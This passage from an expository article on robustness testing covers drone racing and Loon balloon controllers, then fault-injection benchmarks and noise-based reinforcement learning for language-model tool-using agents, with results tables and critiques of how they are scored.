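Simulated tests supported this choice. When the simulator included realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics, a policy trained with domain randomization couldn't finish a lap, while Swift succeeded in every setting. Giving the other methods the same model of sensor errors helped them, but only Swift reliably completed the track. Designers can evidently gain a lot by measuring a particular machine's errors instead of guessing wide ranges for them.

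However, the measurements came from the same track as the races, so they prepared Swift for a limited range of conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make Swift's gate detection fail. A designer could collect data under more lighting conditions, but would first have to think of lighting as a possible disturbance.

Swift also never learned to continue after a crash, because any collision ended the training episode. Human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works. The simulated walker's fall rule similarly keeps the walker from learning to continue after a fall.

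The races provide an unusually good comparison for a field record, because human pilots flew drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's on the same course. But 15 wins in 25 races are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 39% to 79%, and races on a single indoor course don't show how Swift would fly in wind or rain.

### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a company that grew out of Alphabet's research laboratory X, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons couldn't propel themselves sideways, so they steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew in a useful direction. The controller had to keep each balloon near a target on the ground despite changing winds and imperfect wind data.

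The designers trained the controller in simulation. To cope with the imperfect data, they used a self-correcting design and data augmentation, which adds altered versions of the training data.

Freethink's *AI navigation system teaches itself to steer internet balloons* describes a first comparison over Peru in July 2019, in which a balloon using the learned controller stayed consistently closer to the target than one without it. A single pair of balloons can't rule out luck with the wind, so the team ran a larger, 39-day experiment over the Pacific Ocean. The learned controller again did better than Loon's previous one.

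Loon later used it across its fleet. X's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system, as far as the company knew.

*Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Loon's balloons spent an average of about 55% of their time within 50 kilometres of the target, over flights that lasted days or weeks. A balloon cannot always stay within range, because sometimes no wind at any reachable height blows the right way. The same study cites simulations in which success rates varied greatly with the season and region. The 55% average could therefore reflect either excellent or poor steering, depending on the winds during those flights.

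The Pacific experiment is valuable because it had a control group. Both controllers faced stratospheric winds over the same region, so the comparison is better evidence about the learned controller than its raw success rate. The experiment also shows that an operator with enough machines to run two controllers side by side can do a proper experiment outside the laboratory.

Loon closed in 2021, which ended the largest source of field data on this kind of policy. Kowatek's *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies* mentions the high cost of development, and nothing about the closure suggests that the controller failed.

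Research has continued, mostly with reinforcement learning and often in simulation. One later simulated system stayed within 50 kilometres of its target for 25% of its flight, but this figure isn't comparable with Loon's because the wind data were different. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely compared these policies with conventional methods that use a model to plan ahead. Loon's experiment showed that learning beat the company's old controller, but it didn't establish whether learning would beat the best available alternative.

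### What controlled trials miss and field records hide

In a trial, the experimenter knows what the disturbance was and can repeat it for another policy. The experimenter can therefore connect a failure with a cause, as when the gripper stayed open above the knot. But experimenters choose the disturbances, and they tend to choose ones that a robot could plausibly survive. A person who knows which policy is running may also unintentionally interfere more gently with one they favour. Using fixed positions and a fixed moment for the interruption reduces this problem.

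Many trials also apply one disturbance at a time, but snow on a staircase both makes a robot's feet slip and distorts its map. The walking robot ANYmal handled such stairs without falling.

Field records contain combinations of disturbances that nobody planned, but they are often hard to interpret without a comparison. If ANYmal had fallen twice on the mountain, we wouldn't know whether another controller would have fallen ten times or not at all. Miki and colleagues compared their policy with the earlier one on steps and an obstacle course, but not on the hike.

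Selective publication can also distort field records. Suppose five teams each take a robot on a difficult hike, and each robot has a 50% chance of falling. There is a 97% chance that at least one finishes without a fall. If only successful teams publish, readers see a perfect record from a robot that falls on half its hikes. There is no evidence that this happened with ANYmal, but one successful hike isn't enough to rule it out.

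Teams could reduce this problem by announcing a route and a number of attempts in advance, then reporting every attempt. They could also switch between two policies in random order on the same robot, so that both face similar ground and weather. For each run, they would need to log human interventions, detours and hardware repairs as well as falls. A fleet operator could collect enough runs to estimate how often rare failures occur, although companies may be reluctant to publish the runs that went badly.

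## Fault-injection tests of language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions the model writes. The model reads a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. It writes a tool call, such as a bank balance query with the customer's token. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the whole text before writing another call or a final answer.

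Many developers now train language-model agents by reinforcement learning, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. During training, the tools usually work and match their descriptions. In deployment, a server may time out, an update may change a tool's inputs, or a search may return half its results.

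In fault-injection tests, researchers alter the text an agent reads or replace a tool's response with an error, then measure how often the agent still succeeds. They can repeat a server error exactly, which is hard to do with a physical disturbance such as a push to a robot.

### Where the faults enter

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sort 22 types of fault by the part of the decision process each one changes. The last column of the table gives the average drop in accuracy across the 21 models they tested.

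| What the fault changes | Examples | Types | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos in the request, reworded tool descriptions | 4 | 3 |
| Available actions | A second tool with the same name but the wrong inputs, extra tools that look relevant | 6 | 15 |
| Reward-relevant information | Misleading names or descriptions that suggest a tool is cheap or fast | 6 | 41 |
| Dynamics | Timeouts, rate limits, login failures, server errors, unreadable responses, changed response formats | 6 | 29 |

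The faults in the third group are a special kind of false observation, because the agent reads false or confusing text about cost and speed while the reward itself stays the same. Truncated or false tool output, which other benchmarks cover, is also an observation fault.

Eighteen of the 22 types match a specific bug that users of agent software have reported, and the other four rest on looser evidence. Some of the original bugs were in the surrounding program, not the model. In one case, two servers registered tools with the same name and the program froze, which no policy could have fixed. The benchmark instead tests whether the model picks the right one of two tools with the same name.

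### Run-time errors and misleading tools

The benchmark applies its faults to 199 tasks from five earlier test sets, producing 3,522 disturbed versions. To simulate a run-time error, the testing program intercepts the model's first tool call and returns a fixed error message. The model then gets one more turn and scores only if it makes the correct call.

Noisy text lowered every model's score by less than 5 points on average. Typos lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model, but rewording usually made almost no difference.

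Larger models weren't reliably more robust. The 8-billion-parameter LoopTool model lost 30 points after run-time errors, while the 32-billion-parameter version lost 40. Qwen3 lost 29 points at 8 billion parameters, 25 at 14 billion and 38 at 32 billion. Each figure is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so they don't show that greater size makes agents less robust.

The training method made a bigger difference. A 3-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate correct calls fell from 60% accuracy to 2% after run-time errors. A model trained from the same base with reinforcement learning fell from 64% to 32%. The robot arm that learned to close a bin only by imitation had a similar weakness.

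The average of about 30 points for run-time errors hides large differences between errors:

| Error message | Average drop, 21 models | Drop for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 15 | 9 |
| Unreadable response | 14 | 4 |
| Server error | 23 | 10 |
| Changed response format | 30 | 19 |
| Rate limit exceeded | 43 | 64 |
| Invalid or expired login | 49 | 61 |

OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the test, handled four of the six errors fairly well. Its two large drops came from exceeded rate limits and expired logins, where retrying immediately is often wrong. An agent should usually wait after exceeding a rate limit, and it should ask for a new login when its current one has expired, but the scoring counts stopping as a failure in both cases. Without these two errors, o4-mini's average drop would be about 10 points instead of 28.

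The scoring also inflates the drop from misleading tool information. In a typical test, the user asks for a cheap option, and the model picks a tool whose name suggests that it is cheap even though the description lists a higher cost, which is a real mistake. But two of the six types add a tool with an abbreviated name and accept only that tool as correct. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the model gets no credit for calling "country_info.capital" because the only accepted answer is "cou_info.cap".

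Accuracy on these two types was 22% or lower for every model. Without them, the average drop across the 21 models would be about 31 points instead of 41, and o4-mini's would be about 13 instead of 33. The comparison is also flawed because the misleading-information tests leave out one of the five source test sets that the undisturbed score covers.

### What randomized training changed

Zhou and colleagues also tried domain randomization. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with ToolRL, an existing GRPO recipe that rewards tool calls for having the right format, tool name and inputs. They kept the recipe's code and settings but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones, drawn evenly from the 16 types of fault that consist of edited text. Training included no run-time errors. A second version kept about half the examples clean.

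| Model | Accuracy, undisturbed | Accuracy after run-time errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Ordinary ToolRL | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| ToolRL, all examples disturbed | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |
| ToolRL, half disturbed | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 |

Run-time errors lowered accuracy by 23.7 points in the starting model, 31.5 points after ordinary ToolRL training, and 23.1 points after randomized training, which had not included run-time errors. Ordinary training made the model more fragile, and randomized training mostly avoided this while still improving undisturbed accuracy. With randomized training, accuracy after run-time errors was 4 points higher than the starting model's. Zhou and colleagues trained each randomized version only once, so another run might give a somewhat different result.

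They attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying. After a timeout on a balance query, for example, the ordinary model asked the customer for the same token again instead of repeating the call. The failure counts fit this explanation. In 1,194 tests with run-time errors, the ordinary model made no second call in 380 and a wrong one in 428. For the fully randomized model, the counts were about 240 and 462. It gave up much less often, and most of its extra calls were correct.

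"Persistent" is a strong word for this behavior, since the test allows only one more turn. In a further experiment, the timeout recurred on retries, up to three times in all, and the ordinary model's success rate fell from 47.7% with one timeout to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues don't report this test for the randomized models, so we don't know whether those would keep trying or switch to something more useful. Part of the gain also came from login errors, where accuracy rose from 10.6% to 21.6%, but in deployment, repeating a call with an expired login would achieve nothing.

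The improvement on misleading tool information, where the accuracy drop shrank from 45.0 to 33.1 points, is easier to explain because training included such faults. Another model was trained only on noisy text and confusing tool lists to test how much robustness would carry over without direct practice. Some did, as its accuracy with misleading information was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for ordinary ToolRL. Direct practice helped more, with accuracy reaching 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading information.

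### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train agents on tasks in which tools can fail halfway through. Randomizing text in advance can't teach an agent to handle such failures. Their method, NoisyAgent, has the agent work through whole conversations with a simulated customer and simulated tools. The customer can be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details. The tools can return errors, truncated output, false information or too much text.

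The agent attempts each task 64 times. Some attempts are clean, and up to half have faults. GRPO normally compares all attempts at a task with each other by calculating an advantage for each one:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the choices in that attempt more likely. NoisyAgent calculates μ and σ separately for clean and noisy attempts.

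Suppose the agent makes four clean attempts and four noisy ones, earning 1 point for each success. It succeeds in three of the clean attempts and one of the noisy ones.

| Attempt | Advantage, one group | Advantage, separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1 | −0.58 |

With separate groups, a rare success under noise has three times the influence of a clean success, and a failure that the noise may have caused counts for less.

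Training starts without noise. The method then tracks the gap between the agent's success rates on clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. When the gap for a type of noise falls below 5 percentage points, the method makes that noise more severe and applies it to more attempts. The Rubik's cube hand was trained in a similar way, with ranges that widened automatically. However, the method can increase the noise too early. If an agent solves only 4% of its clean tasks, the gap can't exceed 4 points, so the noise would increase even if the agent had learned nothing about handling it.

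Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with GRPO and two of its later variants, DAPO and GSPO. They used AgentNoiseBench, which adds faults from users and tools to two existing benchmarks of customer service, deliveries and travel booking. These are the average success rates over six domains:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, clean | Qwen3-8B, noisy | Qwen3-32B, clean | Qwen3-32B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
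| None | 19.3% | 14.9% | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 28.0% | 21.3% | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| DAPO | 28.5% | 20.9% | 35.7% | 27.0% |
| GSPO | 28.6% | 22.1% | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 37.7% | 32.1% |

GSPO is the fairest comparison because NoisyAgent builds on it. NoisyAgent scored about 4 to 5 points higher than GSPO under noise and between 1 and 2 points higher without it, so guarding against faults didn't reduce nominal performance here. It led in all six domains for both models. But many of NoisyAgent's developers also built AgentNoiseBench, and the training and test faults fall into the same broad categories. The results are therefore better evidence of robustness to familiar kinds of fault than to unexpected ones.

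Removing parts of the method showed that the mixture of clean and noisy attempts matters most. On noisy delivery tasks, the smaller model succeeded 21.5% of the time when trained with the full method, 20.0% without the gradual schedule, and 16.0% without any noise in training. When every training attempt was noisy, success fell to 13.3%, barely above the untrained model's 11.8%. No experiment removed only the separate groups, so their contribution is unclear.

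In noisy retail tasks, NoisyAgent made fewer tool calls per episode than GSPO (11.4 compared with 13.7) and wrote about twice as much text to the user, so its success doesn't seem to come from retrying more. This needn't contradict the AgentRobustBench result, because retrying can help agents that tend to give up after one error, even if agents that already make many calls can gain by dropping the useless ones.

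### When tool errors in training do harm

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, reached a less favourable conclusion about noise. They found that it can noticeably degrade performance, and they call a stable training environment critical. Their agents, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, plan trips within a budget by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. In one experiment, tools failed at random during training, at rates of up to 10%, but not during testing.

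The successful example plans in the study took about nine tool calls on average. If each call fails independently 10% of the time, about 61% of nine-call attempts contain at least one failure. A sensible plan can then score badly because a search failed, and training will discourage the choices behind that plan. NoisyAgent limits this problem by keeping at least half of the attempts free of injected errors.

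The two studies also measured different things. A test without failures can show how much noisy training lowers performance, but not whether it makes agents more robust. Wu and colleagues' result is a good reason not to add random errors carelessly, as is NoisyAgent's poor score when every attempt was noisy, but neither result shows that a well-controlled mixture is harmful.

### Newer models

Most of the models tested so far are small or dated. AgentRobustBench covers open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and o4-mini came out in April 2025. NoisyAgent was tested only on Qwen3 models, also from 2025.

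*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. The study altered one of four things: the user's request, the instructions for doing the task, information carried over from earlier, or the description of a tool. Each alteration removed something, added something irrelevant or made something false, giving 12 combinations. The study applied all 12 to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and law, scored with partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks in ordinary software, scored as success or failure.

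| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → altered | Toolathlon, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 → 55.0 | 25.0 → 18.4 |

Every model lost some performance on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score of the ten on APEX-Agents and lost almost half of it. More capable models tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend could be due to chance. The samples of 25 tasks are also small enough that one task changes a score by 4 points, about as much as GPT-5.6-Sol lost on Toolathlon.

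The most harmful alteration on Toolathlon was removing information from the user's request, which the agent could fix only by asking for it. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the researchers also compared changes to tools. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. A false description causes no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to check. (The 21 points come from only 19 cases.)

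Xu and colleagues then read 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the clean version. The agent never remarked that anything might be wrong in 27 of them, and it didn't suspect the altered input in any of the 30. They examined only failures, so this doesn't show how often agents notice a problem and recover.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark that includes timeouts and server errors, which AgentPerturb leaves out. It also covers GPT-5.5 and other models newer than those in AgentRobustBench. Its faults can be visible, such as an error message, or hidden, such as a negative number of items in stock, and they can be temporary or permanent. The agent can recover from a temporary fault by calling the same tool again, but after a permanent one it has to use another tool or, if there is none, stop.

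The benchmark has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71%. The table shows their success rates with faults, first with the ordinary instructions and then with a warning that tools may fail and advice on how to recover.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
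| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Hidden, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Hidden, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

When warned about faults, Claude performed almost as well with visible temporary errors as with no errors. Its lower score without the warning therefore reflects its default behavior more than a lack of ability. Hidden faults remained difficult even with a warning. A warning also leads the agent to expect faults, so they are no longer unexpected disturbances.

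Zhu and colleagues also compared six open models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in success without faults but only a 5-point rise in the rate of recovery from faults. This is only a rough trend, because the models come from several developers and differ in much besides size. It is consistent with AgentRobustBench's finding that using a larger model doesn't reliably make an agent more robust.

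### Simulated users

Language models also play the users in several of these experiments. In NoisyAgent, Qwen2.5-72B played the customer during training and GPT-4.1 did so during testing. Switching models for the test is sensible because an agent could otherwise learn the habits of one simulated customer, much as a robot can learn to beat one adversary.

Simulated users are probably easier to deal with than people in some ways. When AgentPerturb removes necessary information, the simulated user supplies it as soon as the agent asks. A real customer might misunderstand the question, leave or not know the answer. Simulated users can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, causing the agent to fail for reasons unrelated to the intended fault. Trials with real customers would show how well the simulated results carry over, but these studies don't include any.

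### When retrying is the wrong response

How long an agent should keep retrying depends on whether the fault is likely to clear. Suppose 20% of a tool's errors are permanent, and the rest have a 50% chance of clearing on each retry. The first retry then has a 40% chance of working. Each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is permanent, so the chance that the next retry works falls to 25% after two failed retries and 10% after four. At some point, switching to another tool or reporting the problem is better than retrying.

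In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built this choice into their tests and training. In some episodes the original tool still works despite errors, in others the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest no route works and the agent should stop. Each call to a working tool has a 40% chance of a fault, up to five faults per episode. They tested seven models, mostly older open ones such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, on ten sets of tasks. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 47 points.

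They then tried two remedies on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. One was reinforcement learning in all three kinds of episode. The other was a memory that the model reads while it works. It lists which tools can replace each other, gives rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates the chance of recovery for each tool and type of error. On 402 retail tasks not used in training, the success rate with faults was:

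- 20.1% for the original model
- 26.4% with reinforcement learning alone
- 36.9% with the memory alone
- 40.8% with both

Without faults, each of the four versions succeeded about 64% of the time, so even the best one recovered less than half of the success rate lost to faults. The memory helped most after timeouts, server errors and other clear signals. When a tool returned false facts, adding the memory alone lowered success from 33.8% to 29.2%.

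In these tests, the memory also updated its estimates after each task according to whether the benchmark scored the task as a success. A deployed agent often gets no such feedback. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, a memory with fixed estimates still raised success from 23.2% to 37.8%. The updating version reached 41.6%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the feedback.

According to *BENCH2ROBUST*, an earlier method called PALADIN instead trains agents on recorded attempts that contain injected failures and notes on how to recover, and also retrieves examples of recovery. PALADIN doesn't control whether an episode calls for retrying, switching or stopping.

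Stopping is still the least tested of the three responses. The *BENCH2ROBUST* agents trained on episodes with no working route, but they earned no reward for stopping correctly, and the main tests excluded such episodes. *BENCH2ROBUST* warns that training for persistence could lead to excessive retries against real services, so it reduces the reward for repeated calls. ToolMaze, however, gives credit for stopping when a task has become impossible.

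Retrying can also be harmful when the first call worked. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, a call that returns a timeout has never run, so repeating it is safe. A real timeout only means that no answer arrived in time. If an agent sends a payment, gets a timeout and sends it again, the customer may pay twice. The agent should check whether the payment went through before retrying, or use a payment reference that lets the bank ignore duplicates. A benchmark could test for this by carrying out some calls before reporting a timeout, then counting a duplicate payment as a failure.
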